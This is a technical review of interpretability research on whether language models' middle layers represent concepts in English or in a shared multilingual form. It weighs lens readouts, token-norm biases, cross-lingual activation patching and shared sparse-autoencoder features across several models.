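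*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an example in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens listed "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"), still in Chinese. They took this as a sign that the model in some sense thinks in English and separately represents which language to answer in.

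The logit lens also found "opposite" and then "big" or "large" on this prompt, but not "Chinese". The J-lens is clearly better than the logit lens at finding the expected words on Anthropic's multilingual prompts, but this doesn't show whether the model favours English, because both lenses are limited to the same vocabulary.

### How a neutral concept could read as English

In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls the multilingual results "mildly interesting" and gives several reasons they might be spurious. The vectors for a word and its translation probably point in similar directions and differ mainly by a vector for the language. English tokens may also have slightly longer vectors, because they are more common. Longer vectors give more variable scores, and tokens with more variable scores are more likely to appear in a list of the top few.

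The first of these possibilities changes the meaning of the Chinese swap. Suppose each word's direction is the sum of a concept part, c, and a language part, e for English or z for Chinese:

big = c_big + e  大 = c_big + z

long = c_long + e  长 = c_long + z

A coordinate swap pushes the activation along the difference between two directions. For the English pair, that difference is

(c_long + e) − (c_big + e) = c_long − c_big

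Taking the difference between "big" and "long" cancels the language part. The Chinese pair gives exactly the same difference, so swapping "big" for "long" pushes the model in the same direction as swapping 大 for 长. The successful swap would then show that the model uses a concept of bigness, but not whether it thinks in English.

Real vectors won't split up this neatly, but Schut and colleagues found something close. Their steering vectors for one concept in different languages had fairly high cosine similarity, especially in the early middle layers, and adding a language vector made them more alike. They stress that a language-specific part remained, which they take as evidence against a universal concept space, but Nanda's picture equally predicts this.

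If the state in the middle layers contains mostly c_big, "big" and 大 should score about the same, and a small advantage will decide which comes first. The length of the token's vector, its norm, is one such advantage. A token's score is

score = norm of activation × norm of token vector × cosine of the angle between them

Take an activation of norm 10 that has a cosine of 0.5 with both words. If the English vector has a norm of 1.2 and the Chinese one a norm of 1.0, the scores are

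10 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 6  and  10 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 5

The softmax turns a logit difference of 1 into odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of English, although the activation points equally towards both words. At an activation norm of 20, the odds would be about 7.4 to 1.

Top-k lists, which show only the k highest-scoring tokens, make this worse. Suppose an activation is unrelated to any word in either language, so that all scores scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of 1.2 for English and 1.0 for Chinese, again because of the norms. If both follow a bell curve, an English token is 4.6 times as likely as a Chinese one to score above 3 and more than 13 times as likely to score above 4, so shorter lists tend to contain a larger share of English tokens. English also tends to have more whole-word tokens in the vocabulary, which gives it more chances to appear.

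These numbers are invented, and Nanda offers the norm difference as a plausible guess, not a measurement. Nanda still thinks Anthropic's work, on the whole, suggests that Claude represents things in English by default.

### Correcting the readout

The simplest correction is to divide each score by the norm of the token's vector. In the example, 6 ÷ 1.2 and 5 ÷ 1.0 are both 5, so the preference for English disappears. Anthropic's researchers already correct for the norm this way when they use cosine similarity to measure how strongly a concept is present before a swap. For the J-lens, the relevant norm is that of the token's lens direction, which differs from layer to layer, so dividing by its unembedding norm isn't enough. The correction can also go too far when a token has a short vector because it was rare in training. Its direction may then be mostly noise, and dividing by a small norm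 brings that noise to the top of the list.

A common token can also score highly everywhere for reasons other than its norm, as commas did on GPT-2. Subtracting the token's average score on ordinary text corrects for this. If "big" averages 4 and 大 averages 3, scores of 6 and 5 are both 2 above normal. When Anthropic's researchers measured whether Claude suspected a test, they similarly took the average reading for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". A comparison between languages would need a separate set of control words for each language.

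The baseline text is difficult to choose. If it is mostly English, English tokens will rightly have high averages, and subtracting those averages would penalise English unfairly. Choosing different text would not help if a model really did use English for everything, because English words would then score highly on any text and the correction would remove the effect the researcher was looking for.

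Ranking words only against others in the same language avoids both problems. "Big" might come third among English words and 大 third among Chinese words, which is good evidence that the concept is present. But these ranks don't show which language is stronger, because the method doesn't compare words across languages. The two vocabularies also differ in size, so third place may be stronger evidence in one than in the other.

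With matched translations, the researcher lists the word for one concept in every language and compares only those words, as Wendler's team did. The number of English tokens in the vocabulary no longer matters, but norms still do. Researchers usually then divide by the total so that the languages add up to 100%, which can also mislead. If the English word has a probability of 0.002 and the Chinese word 0.001, English gets 67%, though the lens gives both words very little probability. Tokens that begin the word in two languages also complicate the comparison, because they count for both. To reduce such overlaps, *LinguaMap* (2026) rebuilds whole words from the decoded pieces before identifying their language, but this can't help with words that are spelled identically.

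Finally, the researcher can run the same readout on unrelated text and on random vectors. If "big" ranks just as high in a Chinese passage about train timetables, its appearance in the antonym question means little. If 60% of the top tokens for random vectors are English, finding 60% in the middle of a Chinese sentence is no evidence of thinking in English. Passing both tests would show that the reading is specific to the text, but a neutral concept with a small lean towards English tokens would pass them too.

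Some English readings may still not be artefacts. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tested prompts asking for translations from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. The logit lens gave English function words, such as "the" and "of", a total probability of 0.012 at layer 16. This rose to 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. A fixed advantage for common tokens wouldn't obviously produce such a peak. For translations into Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and then rose to 0.97. Activation patching, which doesn't involve reading tokens, found changes at similar depths. The paper concludes that the model first defaults to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, and only later settles on the requested language. The source text was English, though, so some of the English in the middle layers could have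 come from the prompt.

These results seem to conflict with those of Schut and colleagues, whose lens rarely showed English equivalents for grammatical words in Llama and Aya, but the two studies counted different things. A model may rank "the" highly before the output language is determined, without using it as a step towards any particular French word.

### Three probes, three answers

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several probes to the same activations to test which language the model was using. The study covered up to 12 models and 27 languages. Two of the probes were the logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer to predict the final layer's activation. With both lenses, the researchers generated short continuations from the intermediate layers and ran a language-identification program on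 them.

The third probe didn't use the vocabulary, so token norms and top-k lists can't affect its result. For each layer, the researchers recorded activations on text in each language and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which represents each language's activations as a bell-shaped cloud. A new activation is then matched to the language whose cloud it most resembles.

On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave the most weight to English. The cloud probe gave much less weight to English and more to the language of the question, particularly between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. The difference was clearest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1 8B, where the logit lens gave English a lot of weight but the cloud probe favoured the question's language. In the two models whose training Bayazit and colleagues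 could follow, the two methods seldom agreed on the main language at any stage of training.

The cloud probe is also biased. The researchers fitted the clouds to activations on text in each language, so the probe is best at detecting the language of the input. It may also be detecting script or how the tokeniser divides words. A model's activations could encode that a question is in Turkish while the model processes its content in some other form, and the probe would still detect Turkish. The tuned lens also favoured the languages of the task, but that may be because it is trained to predict the model's output.

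Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which probe is right, because nobody knows the true answer for any activation. Their result still weakens the case for English as a universal internal language. If a strong English signal appears mainly when the probe has to produce words, the signal may reflect how easily the model could express a state in English rather than the language in which the model represents it.

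### Models with less English in their training

Bayazit and colleagues tested whether the preference for English comes entirely from the lens, in which case it should look much the same in every model. They compared Llama 2 7B with two models designed to be multilingual, Aya 23 8B and Apertus 8B, using matched translations and tasks in which English was neither the source nor the target language. In Llama 2, the English word for the answer often kept a fairly high probability across the layers. The effect was weaker in Aya and weaker still in Apertus, where the word in the target language became more probable than the English one at an earlier layer.

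The cloud probe gave different results, which varied by model. In Llama 2, activations that resembled a language other than the prompt's sometimes resembled English and sometimes another language. Aya shifted markedly but temporarily towards English, and Apertus shifted almost entirely towards languages other than English. In OLMo 2, an English-centred model, the probe found languages clearly separate at nearly every layer, though the lens still showed a lean towards English. Training a model to follow instructions, which often uses less multilingual data, made little difference.

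Bayazit and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhong and colleagues, which found different intermediate languages in models not centred on English, including Japanese-centred ones. So an English intermediate stage isn't built into multilingual models or the logit lens. But while a model trained on less English is less likely to organise its concepts around English, its English tokens are also less common and may have shorter vectors. Either explanation would lead to fewer English words in the lens. Separating them would require repeating the comparison after correcting for norms and frequency in each model.

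Qwen is a useful case because its vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens. In the multilingual test on Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team compared the English word for each intermediate with its Chinese equivalent, the answer itself, and a logit-lens reading of the English word. They scored reading by the harmonic mean of the word's ranks and swaps by the change in the probability of the new correct answer. Nanda counts both the reading and swap tests as successful replications, so the J-lens can find English intermediates in Qwen and change answers by swapping them.

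The reading score is based on a harmonic mean rank, so a word can score well by ranking high on only some prompts. A word that ranks first on half the prompts and 1,000th on the other half has a harmonic mean rank of about 2. The score also ranks words against the full vocabulary, so it doesn't remove any advantage that English tokens get from their norms. The Chinese baseline is therefore the most informative part of the design. But if translations differ only by a language vector, similar results from the English and Chinese swaps would be unsurprising and wouldn't show which language Qwen thinks in. Nanda suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

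The same team found Chinese readings for *English* text. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line", the J-lens on Qwen listed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence", followed by "song" or "poem". Similar tokens appeared for crossword clues, wordplay and other ambiguous sentences, and much less often for Wikipedia articles. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun, but removing them had little effect. The researchers had also picked prompts where the tokens were prominent.

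The language of a readout can depend on which language has a single token for the concept. Qwen gives a Chinese readout for an English poem, which would mean it was thinking in Chinese by the reasoning usually applied to English readouts. Nanda's simpler explanation is that Chinese expresses the whole phrase in one token while English needs several, and the basic J-lens can only show single tokens. Nanda expects that models with mostly English vocabularies have the same concept but no token that would reveal it.

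A similar hint comes from Claude, where Anthropic's researchers applied the J-lens to the input side of a transcoder feature that helps to write the French word for "water". The resulting list of tokens included "water", "água", "eau" and the beginning of the Russian word, along with common French words such as "avec" and "dans". The list for the output side was mostly "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea". The top input token alone might suggest an English concept, but the longer list looks more like a concept shared by several languages plus an instruction to use French.

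### Which version of the claim survives?

The evidence doesn't support the strongest claim, that a model translates its input into English, reasons in English words and translates the result back. Whether a probe reads out English varies with the model, the probe and the kind of word, and swapping one English word for another inside the model may act on a concept that isn't specific to English.

The evidence supports a more limited claim fairly well. In models trained mainly on English, the middle-layer states for nouns and verbs are often easier to decode as English than as the language of the text, and directions derived from English are effective at changing them. Token norms probably don't explain everything, given the steering results and the rise and fall of English across layers, but we won't know how much they explain until someone publishes the corrected scores.

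An English-centred space and a language-neutral one may differ only in degree, although Schut and colleagues treat them as competing hypotheses. A model that learned most of its concepts from English text could store them in a form that every language uses but that is still closest to English. Anthropic calls this "a shared representation aligned with English", which fits the evidence better than "thinks in English". Word lists alone aren't enough to show that the representation is shared. Researchers need an experiment in which a concept recorded in one language changes what the model writes in another.

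## Can a concept be moved from one language to another?

A lens shows which words an activation resembles. To test whether languages share concepts, researchers can instead record the activation for a word in one language, copy it into a run that uses other languages, and see what the model writes. This works well for single-word translation in several open models, but it is less clear what the copied activation carries. It could be an idea that belongs to no language, something resembling an English word, or just a push towards a particular output.

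### Copying activations between translations

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, introduced cross-lingual patching. Each of their prompts gives five examples of single-word translation and then a sixth word without its translation. In the source prompt, which supplies the activation, the sixth word might be "Buch" (book), to be translated from German to Italian. In the target prompt, which receives the activation, it might be "citron" (lemon), to be translated from French to Chinese.

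The two prompts differ in input language, output language and concept, so the model's answer shows what the copy transferred. For each combination of concept and language, the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a suitable word. They excluded pairs of concepts whose words shared a first token.

They began by copying the residual stream at the very end of the prompt, just before the answer, one layer at a time. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, 200 pairs of prompts gave this pattern:

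| Layer of the copy | Answer in the example | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon (target) | Chinese (target) |
| 12–16 | limone | Lemon (target) | Italian (source) |
| 17–31 | libro | Book (source) | Italian (source) |

A copy replaces what the model has gathered at that position so far, but later layers can still read more from the target prompt. In the early layers, the position holds nothing specific to the translation, so the copy doesn't disrupt the translation. By layer 12, the position holds the output language but not yet the word to translate, so the model still takes "lemon" from the target prompt and writes it in Italian. After about layer 16, the position holds both the language and the word.

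At least in this task, language and concept appear separately, with language first. The gap between them was smaller in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. Dumas and colleagues also cite a study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order, so language doesn't always come first.

The table lacks the fourth combination, "book" in Chinese. To get it, the researchers copied activations at an earlier position in the prompt. They replaced the activation at the last token of "citron" with the one from the last token of "Buch", at a chosen layer and every layer after it. The model then gave a high probability to 书, Chinese for "book", when the copying started at layer 15 or earlier. After that layer, the model had apparently already transferred the information from the word to the end of the prompt.

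### Separable or entangled?

Dumas and colleagues give two possible explanations for this result. If language and concept are separable, the copy carries "book", and later layers express it in the prompt's output language. If they are entangled, the copy carries "the German word for book", and the model translates that from German to Chinese. Both explanations predict 书, so the result doesn't show that the model has a single concept of a book.

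Averaging can help to tell them apart. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

activation = concept + language

The average over several languages is then

average = concept + average of the language parts

so the concept survives intact. For example, let "book" be (4, 0), and let German add (0, 2) while Spanish and Russian each add (0, −1). The three activations are (4, 2), (4, −1) and (4, −1), and their average is (4, 0), which is the concept alone. If the three languages instead had unrelated vectors for "book", such as (4, 0), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3), the average would be (0, 0) and nothing would be left to translate.

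When Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for a word over five source prompts with different input and output languages, and patched the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose. They compare the effect to a majority vote, in which languages the model processes well compensate for those it processes badly. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples gave no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages, not from averaging alone. The improvement also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

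Some details weaken the conclusion a little. One of the five source prompts gave the word in Chinese, the language of the expected answer. That can't explain the transfer from the German-to-Italian prompt, which contained no Chinese, but it may explain part of the gain from averaging. The two hypotheses are also extremes, and the truth could lie between them. If the vectors for "book" were (4, 1), (3, −1) and (5, 0), the average would again be (4, 0), although each language has a slightly different concept of a book. The experiment therefore shows that the versions are similar enough to average, but they may not be identical. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtler entanglement would need finer tests. They also tested only simple nouns that are easy to picture.

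They also patched averaged activations into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition. Llama 2 7B's definitions matched the reference definitions at least about as well as those it wrote when given the word itself. This is evidence that the patch does more than push the model towards one output word, because a good definition of "ant" doesn't need to contain "ant".

### When shared concepts appear in training

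In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 26 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They used 398 nouns, including abstract and rare ones, and required the model to write the whole word correctly, because a correct first token can continue into the wrong word, as when "organ" becomes "organizer".

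In their main setting, the source prompts never used English or either language of the target prompt. For a French-to-English target, for example, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of Spanish, Mandarin, Cantonese, Polish, Russian, Estonian and Finnish. This rules out the possibility, left open by the earlier design, that a source prompt supplied the answer in the output language.

For most target pairs, patching in the averaged concept produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did throughout training, starting from the first checkpoint at about 48 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the total. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early and that the model doesn't first build a separate set for each language. But many outputs from the first two checkpoints were gibberish, and the model could barely translate, so patching could match ordinary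 translation with few correct words. Shared concepts may well appear as soon as the model can translate at all, but the experiment can't detect them any earlier than that.

Tests on two larger models, with English as the only output language, gave partial support. In Apertus 8B, patching already worked at the first available checkpoint, but that checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens of training, too late to show when the ability began. In OLMo 2 7B, whose training data was English with some other languages mixed in by accident, patching became more successful as training went on.

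EuroLLM translated better in the last tenth of its training, especially from and into languages with less data. For that phase, its developers had switched from parallel texts that mostly paired other languages with English to texts aligned across many languages. Körner and colleagues suggest that this switch improved the alignment between languages. But the developers raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so either change could be responsible.

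### What the successes were made of

Patching often worked better than ordinary translation. Körner and colleagues had native speakers of English, Chinese and Russian label the outputs, and found that some of the gains had a simpler explanation than averaged concepts being purer than those drawn from a single language.

The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". When EuroLLM translated it normally, it could answer "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney". With the patch, it answered "attorney". But the source prompts contained no French, so the patched activation came from words for "attorney" in other languages, most of which don't share the ambiguity. The patched model had an easier problem, so its higher score doesn't show that it translated any better.

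The same applies to words that look alike in two languages. EuroLLM tended to copy the French "tour" into English unchanged, but wrote "tower" when the concept came from elsewhere. The common meaning also doesn't always match the intended one. For the Spanish "mañana", patching changed the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow", though both are correct translations.

These findings undercut the claim of improved translation, but they support the claim that the patch transfers meaning. If the patch had carried spelling, it would not have resolved an ambiguity that exists only in French. Most of the errors also support this claim, because they were partly right rather than unrelated. For example, the model produced "drink" for "liquor", "dress" for "skirt" and "arrow" for "archer". An automatic score would count all three as failures, although each shows that the patch transferred much of the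 concept.

When the source and target prompts used the same pair of languages, patching did no better than ordinary translation and sometimes did worse, which suggests that it doesn't fully erase the original word. Patching also made more mistakes than ordinary translation on the rarest French and Spanish words, so a lab that tested only common nouns would overestimate how well concepts transfer.

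### Swapping a word with the Jacobian lens

Cross-lingual patching replaces a whole activation, which may contain much more than the concept. Anthropic's coordinate swaps are more precise because they change only how much of each chosen lens direction is in the activation. In the Chinese antonym example, exchanging the directions for English "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 to 长. However, this result comes from a single prompt, and the English and Chinese directions probably overlap, so the swap may have added some of the 长 direction itself.

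The swap of "Spanish" for "French" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 concerns the language itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares its effects on four kinds of task:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
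| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

The second kind of task also included questions about the word for "hello", where the answer changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro, where it changed from the peseta to the franc. Across eight passages, answers to the first two kinds of task changed on nearly every trial, while answers to the last two were largely unaffected. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four, so a researcher who only read the lens could not have told which tasks depended on that concept.

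The change of author is stronger evidence than the change from "Spanish" to "French". "Victor Hugo" is not one of the swapped words, so the model must have used the new language to look up the author. The unchanged continuation shows that naming a language and writing in it can depend on different representations.

The swap doesn't show that the output language is fixed. Dumas and colleagues changed the output language from Chinese to Italian by copying the whole activation at layers 12 to 16. The information that controls Claude's output language may lie outside the "Spanish" and "French" directions. The swap also covered the tokens of the question but not every token of the passage, so Claude could still have picked up Spanish from the passage when continuing it. Extending the swap to every token of the passage would test this. The small open models in *JLence* did switch to French when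 continuing, which is another reason not to assume that the separation is general.

### A concept, an English pivot or a push towards a word?

When a patch or a swap produces the right word in another language, there are three main explanations. The model may have a language-neutral concept, which it can express in any language. It may have an English pivot, meaning that the shared representation is shaped by English and other languages are translated into and out of it. Or the intervention may have directly made the output word more likely, without the model using any concept.

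| What to separate | Control | Result that favours the first |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three from general disturbance | Sham swap of the same size between unrelated words | Only the real swap gives the predicted word |
| Neutral concept from output push | Leave the output language out of the source prompts | The transfer still works |
| English pivot from output push | Swap the answer itself and compare the effects by layer | The English swap takes effect in earlier layers |
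| Neutral concept from English pivot | Compare English with other source languages, on equal terms | English has no advantage |

The second and third controls are evidence against an output push, but they don't distinguish a neutral concept from an English pivot. Leaving English out of the source prompts doesn't distinguish them either, because a model with an English pivot would still convert the Finnish and Polish words into an English-shaped form, and their average would have that form too.

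Comparing effects by layer, as Anthropic did with "spider" and "8", works only if the concept and the answer differ in meaning. In the antonym example, "big" and 大 mean the same thing. Nanda expects in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that their directions differ mainly by a language component. If so, swapping the English pair changes the activations in nearly the same way as swapping the Chinese pair, and both swaps will take effect at about the same layer whichever explanation is right. A better test would put the spider question in Chinese, swap the English words "spider" and "ant", and compare the layer where this takes effect with the layer where swapping the Chinese answers does.

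Another Anthropic experiment, conducted only in English, shows that a lens direction can do more than push a model towards a word. Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction late in the network made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases, as expected if the direction pushes towards the word. Removing it earlier, between about 38% and 54% of the way through, barely affected naming France when asked to, but made the model roughly five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different country. At that depth, the model was using the direction to identify which country to avoid. An equal push against another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The same design would work with a French sentence and an English lens direction.

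Körner and colleagues have the most direct evidence on the English pivot. As a control, they took activations from prompts in which EuroLLM copied an English word. If every concept passed through an English-like form, these activations should be the best source. They did better early on when the output was English, but when it was Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. This counts against a strict English pivot in EuroLLM, but the comparison was unfair because the English activation came from one kind of prompt, while the average usually covered 30 language pairs, and Dumas and colleagues had found that mixing languages helps by itself. Comparing English with Finnish or Polish alone would be fairer. In OLMo 2, the English source was generally better than the average, as one would expect if a pivot forms when nearly all the training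 data is English, but English was also the only output language tested.

Languages can also share representations where no pivot is visible. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models. In the middle layers, translations resembled each other more than mismatched sentences did, even in BLOOM, a model with no dominant training language. Under the logit lens, Llama's middle layers leaned towards English and those of Baichuan 2, a mostly Chinese model, towards Chinese, while BLOOM's showed no clear leaning. This suggests that the pivot comes from the training data and that sharing doesn't require one. However, most of the tokens the lens found in BLOOM were symbols with no clear meaning, which weakens this evidence because a representation the lens can't read isn't necessarily neutral.

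Distinctions that English lacks would make a stricter test. English uses "know" for both facts and people, but Spanish has "saber" and "conocer", German "wissen" and "kennen", and Polish "wiedzieć" and "znać". A researcher could average the activations for "saber" and "wissen" and patch them into a prompt that translates into Polish. If the concept passes through the English word, the model should often confuse the two Polish verbs. If it reliably writes "wiedzieć", the patch has carried something more specific than "know". That still wouldn't prove the concept is language-neutral, because a model could keep two senses of "know" apart in a space otherwise organised around English. Dumas and colleagues left out words of this kind, but say they would like to see the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods) tested.

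## Do languages share features and circuits?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) let researchers test narrower questions than patching a whole activation does, such as whether the feature that responds to plural nouns in English also responds to them in Turkish. Studies using these methods have found a good deal of sharing between languages. Their results differ on which layers share most and whether English has a special role, partly because the studies use different dictionaries and define "shared" differently.

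### Grammar features in 23 languages

Grammatical number, gender and tense are convenient to study because linguists have already labelled them in texts from many languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler et al., 2025) uses such texts to compare Llama 3 8B, whose training data was more than 90% English, with Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

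They first trained a probe for each concept in each language, such as one that detects plurals in French, on activations from the model's middle layer, and trained an SAE on the same layer. They then used a fast approximation to activation patching to estimate how strongly each SAE feature influenced each probe, and listed the 32 most influential features for each probe.

The overlap between two languages is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either list. It reached 50%, or about 21 shared features out of the 32 on each list. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Different concepts shared only 13.9% of their multilingual features on average, so a few features that matter for every concept can't explain the overlap between languages.

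The team then ablated features to see which ones the probes depended on. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Removing all such features from Llama 3 cut the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Because this definition includes features shared only by similar languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, they also tried removing just the quarter of the multilingual features that the most languages shared. Accuracy fell to 64%, so a small set of widely shared features accounts for most of the effect.

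But the probes aren't part of the model. A translation test came closer to showing that the model itself uses these features. The researchers had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one multilingual feature at a multiple of its highest observed value. This was often enough to change a translation from present to past tense, or from singular to plural, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. For some concepts, though, changing one feature often wasn't enough.

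The researchers chose these features by hand and tuned the strengths by trial and error, sometimes separately for each language. The strengths typically had to be higher than any that occur in real text. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. The test therefore shows that one feature can control tense or number in several languages, but not that the model normally uses that feature to do so.

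### "The opposite of small" in three languages

A model could share features across languages but connect them differently in each one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined these connections in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew an attribution graph for each prompt.

The three graphs were similar. Each had features for the operation (finding an antonym), for the operand (smallness) and for the language of the answer. The researchers changed these one at a time. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of the question. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" ones, also from English, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the question. Replacing the language features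 changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

The synonym swap needed about four times the features' natural strength, which is a large intervention, but the threshold was about the same in all three languages. If the English features had fit Chinese poorly, the swap would presumably have needed more strength there.

Even within this one experiment, the amount of sharing depends on how you count it. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) remained in all three graphs after the researchers pruned the less influential features. The antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend. The method treats attention as fixed, so the graphs can't show whether this important step works the same way in each language.

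The shared features for saying "large" often promoted the English word more strongly than its translations, and producing the word in other languages depended more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's representation is multilingual, with English as the default output.

To see how general the sharing was, they collected paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages, they measured what fraction of the features active in either version of a paragraph were active in both, and compared this with the fraction for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to a language, while those in the middle were shared more. Haiku shared more features than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. These pairs don't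 share an alphabet, so shared spellings probably don't explain the increase.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that this measure of overlap also grows with the length of the text. Longer texts might simply give irrelevant features more chances to fire in both versions, so they compared only the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. Translations overlapped more in their last sentences than in their first, while unrelated paragraphs overlapped less. They interpreted this as the model building a fuller understanding as it processes the text. Because of this length effect, overlap figures from short snippets aren't comparable with those from whole paragraphs.

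Other groups have rebuilt the method for open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, an August 2025 report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations, says that these replications reproduced many of the Haiku findings. The models were small, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and their mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's. In many cases, the dictionary missed too much of the activations for researchers to trace the important circuits. A team that trained its own models tested the multilingual circuit more directly.

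### Varying the share of English

Brinkmann and colleagues found similar overlaps in Llama and Aya, and suggest that a model may not need balanced training data to develop shared features. But Llama and Aya differ in many ways besides their share of English training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) varied that share experimentally in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained four 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on web text that was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English, with the rest divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They also trained four tiny 4-layer models on children's stories in the same proportions. All eight models used a tokeniser built from equal amounts of each language, and the researchers trained the CLTs on equal samples too.

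For each CLT feature, the team counted the text sequences in each language that activated it, and turned the counts into an entropy score:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is one language's share of the sequences that activated the feature. The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and log 5, or about 1.61, for a feature equally active in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the share of English. A Llama model with about a billion parameters showed the same pattern. The 4-layer models did not, perhaps because they were too shallow to develop separate stages.

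The team also traced prompts such as "the opposite of 'men' is" in all five languages. As in Haiku, the circuits passed through shared features in the middle layers and language-specific ones at either end. On these prompts, some early features resembled Haiku's markers for an open quotation mark in a given language, but they did not appear consistently on other prompts. The output language depended mainly on a few late features that were active on a large proportion of a language's tokens. Replacing one language's late features with another's made output in the new language much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustment.

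The results differ from the Haiku study's on the role of English. Harrasse and colleagues compared the output directions of the features behind each answer with the answer's own token and its English equivalent. Neither token ranked consistently higher in any of the mixtures. They didn't correct for the length of the token vectors, but leaving out that correction should have helped English in the models trained mostly on English, so the absence of a bias is more convincing. However, their test used ranks, while the Haiku study measured how strongly features pushed towards each word. A feature could rank both words highly yet push harder towards one.

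Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle representation a "pivot language", which in their usage needn't resemble English. They conclude that it emerges without English dominance, and present this as a challenge to the view that models think in English. The conclusion fits the balanced model well, since its training data contained no more English than Arabic. But English made up at least a fifth of the data for all eight models, and no other language was dominant in any of them. We therefore can't tell from these models whether the shared representation would look the same without English, or whether a model trained mostly on Arabic would lean towards Arabic.

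Even when languages share features in the middle layers, a concept may be missing in some of them. In the model trained on 90% English, Arabic made up 2.5% of the data, or about 90 million tokens. On the antonym prompt, a group of features for men and women appeared in most of the other languages but not in Arabic, a gap that an average over all features would have hidden. In models trained on 50% English or less, the group appeared in Arabic too. Adding the missing features to the Arabic run produced the right answer, but the researchers tried a range of strengths and also turned down features that were copying "men" from the prompt.

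### Which layers are shared?

In both Haiku and the 12-layer models, the middle layers are the most shared across languages. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* reports a different pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs and the same five languages as Harrasse's team. Shared features dominated the early layers, while the middle layers held both shared and language-specific features. Every language had features of its own, which the paper presents as evidence against the middle layers being centred on English.

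One possible explanation is how a study treats weak activations. Harrasse and colleagues calculated their entropy score on both the 100 sequences that activated a feature most strongly and a large general sample. Features looked more shared in the general sample, especially in the earliest layers. Many features there respond mainly to a single token, but the dictionary has too few features to give every token its own, so some also respond to unrelated tokens in other languages. Counting every activation would therefore make these features look multilingual, even though the tokens have no common meaning. It is unknown whether this explains the Gemma result, but rescoring Gemma's features on their strongest activations would be an easy way to find out.

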